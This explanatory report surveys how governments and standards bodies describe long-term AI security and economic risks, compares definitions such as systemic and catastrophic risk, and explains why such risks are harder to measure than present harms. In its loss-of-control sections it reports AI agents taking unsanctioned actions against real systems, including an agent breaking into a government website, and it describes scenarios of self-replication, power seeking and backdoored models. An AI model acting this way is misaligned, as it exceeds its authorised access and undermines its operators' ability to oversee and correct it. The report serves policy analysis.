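# Long-Term National Security and Economic Risks of AI as a Basis for Government Standards

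## What are long-term AI risks, and what is standards work?

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies that test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and write guidance for the companies that build them. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Both bodies justify their work largely by citing harms that have not yet happened or have so far been small. Their concerns include AI models that help someone build a biological weapon or attack an electricity grid, and AI systems that act outside their operators' control. Governments also worry about economic risks, including dependence on foreign technology, instability in financial markets, and the rapid loss of very many jobs.

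Safety standards have more often followed disasters than preceded them. Massachusetts enacted a legal code for steam boilers in 1907, after decades of explosions, and its drafters knew a lot about how boilers failed. There is no comparable record of AI models causing citywide blackouts, so officials who want a standard to address that risk have to argue from tests, scenarios and expert judgement. Their critics answer that the harms AI already causes, which are documented and have victims, deserve attention first.

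### The parts of a risk

Risk analysts use separate terms for four things that people often lump together in everyday speech. A *hazard* is anything that can do damage, such as an AI model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls substations. *Exposure* is whatever the hazard can damage, in this case the substations that run the flawed software and the homes and hospitals that depend on them. *Likelihood* is the chance that the damage occurs in a given period, and *severity* is how bad it is when it does. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, follows the usual convention of defining risk as a combination of likelihood and severity.

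The simplest way to estimate a risk is to multiply its probability by its cost. Suppose a blackout would cost £10 billion and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is £100 million a year, the same as from a type of fraud that costs £100 million every year. Last year's bank records can confirm the fraud figure, but the blackout figure depends on a probability that nobody has observed. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss drops to £10 million a year.

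Distinguishing exposure from hazard helps governments decide whom a standard should bind. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, warned of a steep rise in attacks. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reported that its chief executive, Richard Horne, attributed the rise to scale rather than new methods of attack, because attackers can now find and exploit far more long-tolerated weaknesses. In its announcement of the warning, *Cyber chief*, the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations open. So the AI model raises the likelihood of an attack, but much of the exposure is old. A standard for grid operators would reduce the exposure but not the hazard, which a standard for AI developers would address.

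### Long-term risk and present harm

A *long-term risk* is a possible harm that depends mainly on future events or future AI capabilities, so past records are little help in estimating its size. A *present harm* is one that AI systems already cause and that people can count in records, complaints or audits.

In security, an AI-enabled attack on a power grid is a long-term risk. Its size depends on what the next models can do, whether a hostile state or a criminal gang chooses to use them, and how many weak points the grid still has by then. Deepfake fraud, in which criminals use synthetic video or audio of a real person, is a present harm. When an employee sends money after a video call with a faked finance director, there is a record of the bank transfer and perhaps a police report. Analysts can add up such cases, though the total will be too low if embarrassed firms keep quiet.

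Economic risks can also be long-term or present. Mass displacement of workers is a long-term risk because it depends on which tasks future systems can perform, what they will cost, how fast employers adopt them and what new work appears. Employment statistics will show job losses only after they happen, and even then it will be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of a recession. A hiring tool that marks down women or older applicants does harm now, and an auditor can test for this by giving it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex or age and comparing the scores.

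"Long-term" therefore refers to uncertainty and dependence on future capabilities, not to a fixed number of years. The NCSC told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack within two years on critical national infrastructure, such as power and water supply, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). Such an attack is still a long-term risk because there is no series of past AI-powered blackouts from which to estimate its cost. A biased hiring tool, by contrast, is a present harm even if it lowers someone's earnings for thirty years.

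Other official warnings do not specify when the risk would arise. In a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, AISI said it was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the letter as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Counts of past incidents could not settle whether those techniques will be adequate, because the systems do not yet exist.

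A long-term risk can become a present harm. Burnham told the same committee that there was evidence of AI assistance in a cyberattack that forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline. Burnham also said there were more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Attacks of this type became a present harm once officials could count them month by month, but an AI-enabled attack that takes down the national grid is still a long-term risk.

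The word "security" does not separate long-term risks from present ones either. AISI's remit includes fraud and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images, both of which have victims today. Under its published task list, CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A test can demonstrate that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that anyone will use it or how many people would suffer. A risk can therefore be "demonstrable" in this sense even if the harm has never occurred.

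### From a measurement to a law

Standards work turns knowledge about a technology into documents that other people can follow. In AI, it progresses roughly from measurement to evaluation, guidelines, consensus standards and then law. The grid example shows what each stage adds.

*Measurement* assigns a number to a property by a method that others can repeat. One example is the share of known flaws in a piece of control software that a model finds within an hour. Measurement is difficult because a model may do well on one run and badly on the next, and its score can depend on the tools it has and the wording of the task. NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators get more valid statistics if they state the statistical model they use to analyse their results.

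An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. It uses measurements to answer a practical question, such as whether a model could help an amateur break into a substation. This example concerns *uplift*, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with an AI model's help, compared with using other available tools. NIST has released a draft on how to evaluate uplift, SP 2400-801, for public comment until 22 February 2027. CAISI evaluates particular models, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026.

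A *guideline* recommends a practice. Writing one requires judgement, because test results alone can't determine how much ability is too much. In autumn 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. The practices cover incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' rules or safeguards. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting, the recommended steps include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and confirming containment before the agents go back to work.

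A *consensus standard* is a document that companies, governments and other interested parties have agreed on under the rules of a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It sets out requirements, methods or definitions, and it too is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. NIST contributes to this process through what it calls "zero drafts". ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a task group that develops these drafts with outside parties, then submits them to the standards process led by the private sector. This stage adds the parties' agreement, which gives the companies under discussion a large say in the text.

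*Law* makes a requirement compulsory. In the US electricity sector, for example, an industry-funded body called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation drafts cybersecurity standards for the grid. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, utilities that break them risk fines. Voluntary documents can also become binding in practice without legislation. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists several ways this can happen, including procurement terms, contracts with suppliers, and courts that come to treat common practice as the measure of reasonable care.

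The stages do not always come in this order. Congress passed a law in 2020 requiring NIST to write a voluntary AI risk framework, and the European Union adopted its AI Act before the technical standards meant to support it were ready.

Different organisations handle different stages of standards work. A standards body convenes the parties and publishes what they agree, but it does not normally inspect anyone. NIST, founded in 1901, is a hybrid of government agency and standards body. It keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks, and The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) notes that it is also widely credited with setting US data encryption standards. In AI, it mostly produces measurement methods and guidelines.

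Safety institutes such as the AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI test models and study ways to make them safer. AISI describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". CAISI works with developers through voluntary agreements and has about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Regulators have legal powers over an industry and can demand information, approve or forbid activities, and impose penalties. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make CAISI permanent by statute, called its evaluations essential for "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators" at a 2026 hearing. Sectoral regulators are agencies that each supervise one industry. On that view, CAISI supplies the tests and others decide what to do about the results.

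### Founding and renaming, 2023 to 2026

In its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, NIST asks organisations to *govern* (assign responsibility for AI risk), *map* (work out where a system could do harm), *measure* and *manage*. The framework covers bias and privacy alongside safety and security, so it applies to present harms as well as long-term risks.

The institutes came later that year, around the international AI safety summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November. The UK's AI Safety Institute was the world's first with public backing, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, within NIST, at the same time, just after President Joe Biden signed an order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI.

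On 14 February 2025 the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, and that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the release that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, he added in a written statement to Parliament (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) that other parts of his department dealt with bias and discrimination.

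The American change followed on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But national security testing continued. The old institute had formed a taskforce for it in November 2024, and according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the group had grown under CAISI to more than ten agencies by May 2026. Critics thought the removal of the word "safety" was more significant than either government admitted.

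The most recent change came on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The order's stated reason, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use. MeriTalk reported that Trump said the same day, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial."

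Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that far surpasses human abilities. For now, the order instead gives "super intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. The order doesn't change any statute or impose any duty on companies, but it did give the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress.

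CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the one Lutnick issued in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

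## How do governments describe the long-term risks to security and the economy?

Official texts on AI describe four dangers: hostile actors may use a model's capabilities, a country may fall behind a rival or come to depend on one, AI systems may escape their operators' control, and the technology may disrupt an economy even if nobody misuses it. Most governments mention more than one of these, but they differ in which they stress. This affects standards because each danger calls for requirements on a different party. Fear of attackers leads to tests of models and rules for grid operators, while fear of dependence leads to rules about suppliers.

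Officials rarely use the word "long-term" when discussing these risks. One exception is the UK minister Kanishka Narayan, who described a "long-term, science-led approach" to emerging AI risks in a March 2026 written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*. Narayan said these risks include the possibility of very rapid progress that transforms society and national security.

### Hostile use of AI capabilities

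The US government's main statement on these risks is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. In it, the administration warned that the most powerful AI systems may soon create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models for these risks, together with the models' developers and agencies that have expertise in weapons.

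The plan also recommended requiring institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Even if an AI model explains how to make a pathogen, the user still needs the material, so a standard for DNA suppliers can block an attack that standards for AI developers fail to prevent.

China's equivalent is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the committee that writes the country's national cybersecurity standards, published the first version in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework warns that models absorb basic knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons during training, and that terrorists or extremists could then extract it. Among other measures, it says developers should keep sensitive material in these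 fields out of the training data. American officials concentrate on testing the finished model. The two approaches can work together, though filtering is of little use against a model that can work out the missing steps.

In the UK, Narayan, who by then attended cabinet as AI minister, set out the government's position on 12 October 2026 in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, and a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The statement starts with the present harms of deepfake fraud and "nudification" tools that criminals use for blackmail, then discusses AI-enabled attacks on businesses and public institutions. In the speech, Narayan said a successful attack on the government's own defences was "likely, if not inevitable", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

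Most of the measures Narayan announced in response would reduce exposure rather than the hazard. In two pilot programmes, government teams had used frontier models to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, and Narayan extended the work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, a central monitoring service had already helped to cut the time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. Officials can count results like these, so progress is easier to report on cyber defence than on the other long-term risks, but the counts do not show how many weaknesses remain.

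### Falling behind, or depending on someone else

*Winning the Race*, the administration's Action Plan, describes security risk as part of an argument about leadership in AI. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", the administration wrote, and will gain broad economic and military benefits too. It therefore treated heavy domestic regulation as a danger in its own right, because such regulation would slow American companies down.

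Several of the plan's recommendations follow from this. The plan says the government should export complete packages of American AI to its allies, including chips, models, software and standards. It also says American diplomats should resist Chinese influence in the international bodies that write technical standards. It asks CAISI to examine Chinese models for hidden backdoors and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, which is a rather different job from testing American models for dangerous abilities, also assigned to CAISI. Finally, it recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

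The weak point in this account is the claim that American leadership in AI brings safety. A lead over China may well give the United States military advantages and more say over standards, but it offers no obvious protection against an American model that a criminal misuses or its developer fails to contain. In 2026 the American company OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its AI agents, as TechRadar reported in *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. Three other American companies, Anthropic, Meta and Google, also disclosed incidents.

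British ministers discuss dependence as buyers of AI. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, argued that a country's economic, energy and defence security now depended on having a say in where companies build AI systems, how the systems work and who controls them. Government Technology's *Tech secretary calls for greater control over AI to protect national security* reported that she also promised a plan for British AI hardware. In remarks quoted by Public Sector Executive, Kendall defined AI sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies" in national priorities, which stops short of self-sufficiency, and said that Britain would keep using the best technology available.

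In October, Narayan said that much of the technology that will shape Britain's economy and security comes from abroad, which made control over it a question of national security and "also a question of democratic power" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*).

Britain depends chiefly on the United States for AI, and even an ally can restrict access. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. By 12 October AISI was again testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* asked in effect whether this access would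 last, and quoted Narayan's reply that anyone reliant on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A technical standard cannot remove that kind of dependence, because AISI's access depends on voluntary agreements and American goodwill. Shared methods may still make Britain a more useful partner. The day after the speech, the UK and Canada renewed an agreement on coordinated evaluations, staff exchanges and work on technical standards (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

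The 2024 version of China's framework warns of the security risk that "certain countries" could use export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. The American plan, by contrast, treats export controls on advanced chips as a security measure. Both governments want trustworthy supply chains, but a common standard would require them to agree on who is untrustworthy.

### Loss of control

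The UK government now gives loss of control more weight than the other governments compared here. Narayan told Parliament that as AI systems become more powerful, "we must also prepare" for serious incidents, meaning those in which AI agents act beyond their instructions. The promised measures included a government plan for responding when agents cause serious harm, and research into hardware that could verify developers' claims about their systems. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further, warning in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems improve themselves without human direction.

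Some of this has already happened on a small scale. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people during ten evaluation runs. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The Australian government was not aware of the agent accessing any personal medical records. These incidents are present harms or near misses, while Burnham worries about far more capable systems.

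Narayan compared the present moment with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate of four people. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little, Narayan said, because the state could not enforce them. AISI, with more than 100 technical specialists, is the nearest modern counterpart. The comparison is awkward for the government because the 1833 inspectors had legal duties to enforce the law against mill owners, while AISI, as Schwab and colleagues point out, has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit.

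Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that studies the social effects of data and AI, similarly complained to ITPro that the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Polo added that even incident reporting was only under consideration, and might apply to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of any incident, rather than to the AI companies.

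The official texts support Polo. In the speech, Narayan described changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets rules for services such as health, energy and water, as though they were settled. But the written statement published the same day said ministers were "considering" how to strengthen the bill, and gave near-miss reporting as an example of what they might examine. AISI said in a paper published that day, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to help companies develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. Seven weeks later, Burnham's announcement again asked companies to be transparent and left the stronger commitments to an international agreement. The government can reply that Britain has few means of compelling companies based in California,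 and that a developer threatened with legal duties might stop sharing its models. Those are reasons for caution, but in giving them the government would also concede that the scheme depends on the companies' consent.

American policy gave loss of control much less space in 2025. The Action Plan comes closest to the subject in a passage on research into interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), control and robustness. It says that developers poorly understand the inner workings of frontier models, which makes the models hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The passage treats unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI. The emphasis changed in 2026. Executive Order 14409 created a designation in June for models with strong cyber capabilities, and in autumn NIST and two security agencies issued voluntary practices for agents that act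 without instruction.

Version 2.0 of the Chinese framework includes preventing loss of control among its guiding principles. It describes systems that might one day acquire outside resources, copy themselves and seek power. The Chinese and British governments therefore describe this danger in rather similar terms, though their accounts of dependence differ.

A group of mostly smaller states has asked for the firmest measures. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories at launch included the leaders of Canada, Australia, Germany, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution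 that would set standards and convene governments when models cross *capability thresholds* (levels of measured ability at which extra duties or safeguards apply).

The statement contains no treaty commitment, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* noted that it specifies no thresholds. It is softer than the call for binding international oversight described in The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust in AI*. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list. At a conference in Singapore three weeks later, the US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said countries could not turn cybersecurity over to slow-moving international institutions.

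### How large does a catastrophe have to be?

Governments can leave the size of a danger vague in a speech, but they have to specify which risks count when they write a law that imposes duties. The European Union defines these risks in general terms, while several American states use numerical definitions.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines *systemic risk* as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", as a flaw in one model would if hundreds of hospitals and banks had built products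 on it. In finance, the term means the risk that one failure spreads through the whole system.

A recital, an explanatory passage before the Act's articles, lists examples including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, help with weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and harmful bias and discrimination. European legislators thus grouped present harms with long-term risks, whereas the UK government told AISI to leave bias to others. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. The scheme's only figure is a training threshold of 10^25 computing operations, above which the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

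California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets numerical thresholds for harm. It applies to *frontier models*, defined as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

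The definition can apply before anyone has died, because the floor describes the size of the harm that a developer must foresee, and the developer makes the estimate. The conditions on conduct may matter more than the numbers. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find flaws in a power grid, chooses the targets itself, directs each step, and causes a blackout that kills 200 people. The attack easily passes the casualty floor but does not clearly fit the definition, because the gang was supervising the model, the weapon was not one of the four listed types, and the model never escaped anyone's control. This example is close to the case that British and American officials describe most often.

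The single-incident rule also excludes large losses that build up from many smaller incidents. If criminals used one model in 500 unrelated frauds of $10 million each, the victims would lose $5 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. Schwab and colleagues summarise a comparison of SB 53 with the EU Act in which Gomez and colleagues (2026) identified the lack of a mechanism for adding up related incidents that individually fall below the threshold.

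The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set a higher casualty threshold than California's law, defining "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then brought the text close to California's, including its threshold of more than 50 people, and the law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. A common definition lets developers use one analysis for several states. Legislators had no record of losses from which to derive either 50 or 100, and New York's quick move from 100 to 50 suggests that agreement between states mattered more than the exact figure.

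### How middle powers describe the risks

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues examined what such jurisdictions have written into their laws, guidance, strategies and bills. Their sample of twenty "AI middle powers" includes the UK, Japan, Kenya, Brazil, South Korea and the EU as a jurisdiction in its own right. They read 101 documents adopted or published by 30 July 2026 and coded each provision.

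A provision counted as covering systemic risk only if it concerned harm above a set level of severity. The researchers accepted two tests of severity, neither with a numerical threshold. The first, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), required that the risk could plausibly lead to a serious incident, such as death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The second, from finance, required the impairment of all or part of a sector, with potentially serious consequences for the real economy. The coders also treated loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction as automatically specific to general-purpose AI, because narrow systems do not carry those risks.

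Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one provision on assessing systemic risk. Only four had put one into binding law, and of those, only the EU and South Korea applied theirs to model developers. The assessments covered cyber risk and fundamental rights in 21 provisions each, and threats to democracy in 15. Loss of control and weapons dominate speeches but are fairly rare in the documents that assign someone a duty. Each appeared in 11 provisions, most of which were either from the EU or ones in which a public authority did the monitoring itself.

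The researchers left out defence and national security documents, many of which are secret, so these counts understate how much attention governments pay to hostile use. They also based their categories partly on EU law, and they acknowledge that the EU's high score reflects this.

Of the jurisdictions in the sample, only South Korea has passed its own law that requires AI to be assessed before release. That law, the AI Framework Act, covers critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, as well as risks in general. It does not mention weapons or loss of control. A Korean standard for assessing risk would therefore start from the systems people rely on, rather than from a list of dangerous things a model might do.

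Singapore has kept its own AI testing framework voluntary while seeking firmer rules internationally. The framework, AI Verify, is the only document outside the EU in which Schwab and colleagues found an assessment of weapons risk before release. The government has also published detailed testing methods for others to use. Its prime minister signed the September statement, and that same month its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. An international rule is attractive to a small state that buys its models from abroad, because such a state has little leverage of its own over the developers.

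Even where governments name the same danger, their wording can be too different to support a common standard. Schwab and colleagues found four versions of loss of control:

- ethics principles in the United Arab Emirates that forbid AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving people;
- limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch in the Australian state of New South Wales;
- human approval for critical autonomous actions in India's guidelines;
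- a commitment not to proceed with a model if the risk is unacceptable, in the EU's code of practice.

An engineer could already test for a working kill switch, but testing whether a model will ever deceive anyone is still a research problem. No two of the four use the same threshold or trigger.

### Is economic harm a risk in itself?

In these texts, "economic risk" can mean harm that AI does to an economy by working as intended, damage from an attack or accident, or the loss of markets to a competitor.

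American federal policy mostly uses the last of these. The Action Plan expects AI to complement workers rather than replace them. It treats job displacement as a matter for research and labour policy, recommending that the Department of Labor study the effects of AI on jobs and fund rapid retraining for people who lose theirs. The plan's recurring economic concern is that another country will build the industry first. Kendall used similar language in the UK in June 2026, calling AI the "engine of economic power and hard power" (*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*).

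The state laws cover only damage. In California, a billion-dollar loss counts only if it is a loss of property from one of the listed kinds of incident. The legislature specified that a fall in the value of shares does not count, so a stock market crash set off by AI trading systems would not meet the threshold through share losses alone. Mass unemployment is not covered at all, because it destroys no property and cannot be traced to a single incident.

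China's framework comes closest to treating economic disruption as a risk in itself. It separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use, and adds a third category for secondary effects on society. The third category includes changes in the structure of employment, because AI may reduce demand for traditional labour even when every system works properly.

The EU's position is more ambiguous. The legal definition of systemic risk includes a significant impact on the EU market, but "market" there means the single market in which companies sell AI models, and the wording reflects the EU's legal power to regulate that market. The recital gives economic security as an example of what systemic risks may affect. A developer could reasonably read this as covering an attack on the payments system, but it is much less clear that the developer would have to assess job losses caused by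 its model, for example among accountants.

South Korea's reference to financial stability introduces systemic risk in the financial sense, about which central banks have issued their own warnings. Market structure gets less attention. Schwab and colleagues would count a country's dependence on a few suppliers of models or computing power as a systemic risk if AI caused it, it could impair a whole sector, and someone had a duty to keep it under review. They found only five provisions on any kind of concentration of power. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had committed to monitoring partnerships between AI companies, and was the only competition authority in the sample with such a role.

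Narayan's speech contains all three ideas. Narayan acknowledged people's anxiety about their jobs and promised that the government would "never leave working people to bear the cost of this change". The promise included no measure of that cost and no standard to limit it, though the speech was quite specific about software flaws. This is typical of the texts. A government can test whether a model can break into a network and base guidance on the result, but none of these texts contains an equivalent test for whether a model will cause unemployment.

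### The main texts compared

| Text | Danger it stresses | Economic harm appears as | Numerical floor for harm | Standard or measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Losing the lead to China; hostile use | Lost competitiveness | None | CAISI tests of frontier models; checks on Chinese models |
| UK speech and statement, October 2026 | Cyberattack; loss of control | Costs to workers; foreign dependence | None | Voluntary best practice; incident reporting under consideration |
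| EU AI Act, 2024 | Large-scale effects of the most capable models | Effects on the EU market and economic security | None (models presumed in scope above 10^25 operations) | Binding assessment and testing by developers |
| China's framework 2.0, 2025 | Misuse, loss of control and social effects together | A risk in itself, through employment | None | National technical standards and guidance |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act as amended | Weapons, autonomous crime, loss of control | Property damage from one incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Safety frameworks that developers must publish |
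| South Korea's AI Framework Act | Harm to infrastructure, health and rights | Financial instability | None | Binding risk management by AI businesses |

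## Why are long-term risks harder to measure than present harms?

A regulator who suspects that a bank's lending software treats one group unfairly can ask for the loan files, but an official who worries about an AI-enabled blackout has no such files to request. Evidence about a present harm usually includes a record of events, identifiable victims, and other people to compare them with. It measures the harm itself, it stays useful for a while, and officials can normally publish it. Evidence about long-term risks tends to be weaker on all six points, though events in 2026 improved it on some of them.

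### Records, victims and comparison groups

Australia has a compulsory register of data breaches. Computer Weekly's *Fewer data breaches in Australia, but human error now a bigger threat* reported 532 notifications in the first half of 2025, 10% fewer than in the previous six months. The register covers breaches of every kind, so analysts have a baseline against which they might detect a rise due to AI.

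Individual agencies also keep counts. At Services Australia, which delivers the country's public health insurance, privacy incidents rose from 3,646 in 2020–21 to 11,413 in 2024–25, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. The record is late and imperfect, but auditors can check it. They found that over six years the agency had processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time.

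AI attacks have caused no recorded blackouts, but the reason is unclear. Such attacks may be very unlikely, models may have become capable of them only recently, or the people with the means may not have wanted to try.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, placed both kinds of risk in one matrix of likelihood and impact. They rated human extinction from runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, and bias as extremely high likelihood and lower impact, but called these placements hypothetical. More loan files or hiring audits could change the estimate for bias, whereas the estimate for extinction depends almost entirely on judgement. Sætra and Danaher also warned against overlooking real dangers and against imagining ones that don't exist. A government can use records to find either mistake fairly quickly when the harm is present, but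 it could go on making either for years when the risk is long-term.

Present harms are also easier to measure because their victims can be identified. In March 2025, a contractor to a reconstruction agency in New South Wales uploaded a spreadsheet about flood victims to ChatGPT. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reported that analysts went through more than 12,000 rows and found data on up to 3,000 people. The agency took over six months to disclose the breach. It had no evidence that any third party had seen the data, so the extent of the harm is still uncertain. But the people affected can complain, sue, or explain how the breach harmed them. A future blackout has no victims yet, so officials have to estimate how many people it would affect.

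A comparison group helps to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. In January 2026 Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, began requiring advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states. Private companies review the requests and may use AI (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). An analyst could compare how often patients had these procedures before and after January, in the six states and elsewhere. Even this comparison would not isolate the effect of AI, because the companies can also earn a share of the money saved when Medicare does not pay a claim, and a human clinician must review every denial. It would still be far better than any comparison available for an attack that disrupts a whole country such as Britain, because there is no otherwise similar country without AI to compare it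 with.

### Ability, ageing and secrecy

In the lending case, auditors measure the harm directly by counting wrongful refusals. For an attack on the grid, testers can measure only the model's ability, which is just one of the things a blackout would require.

Suppose testers know a model's success rate to within a few points, but analysts put the yearly chance that a capable group tries an attack between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. Their damage estimates would then span a factor of 100, and further tests of the model would not narrow that range.

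Evidence about long-term risks also goes out of date faster. An audit of last year's loans remains true of those loans and of the people the bank turned away, even if the bank has since replaced its software. A finding that nobody can carry out a certain attack may stop being true when the next AI model appears. PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, had two serious flaws that its security team had known about since at least 2024. The team saw no practical way for attackers to use them, and work on a fix stalled, according to Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026). Two years later, AI agents helped researchers find a way. A researcher at the security company Wiz told WIRED that an attacker could not have used the bug, "at least, not a human one" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*). The team's mistake was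 to assume that its judgement about human attackers would stay true.

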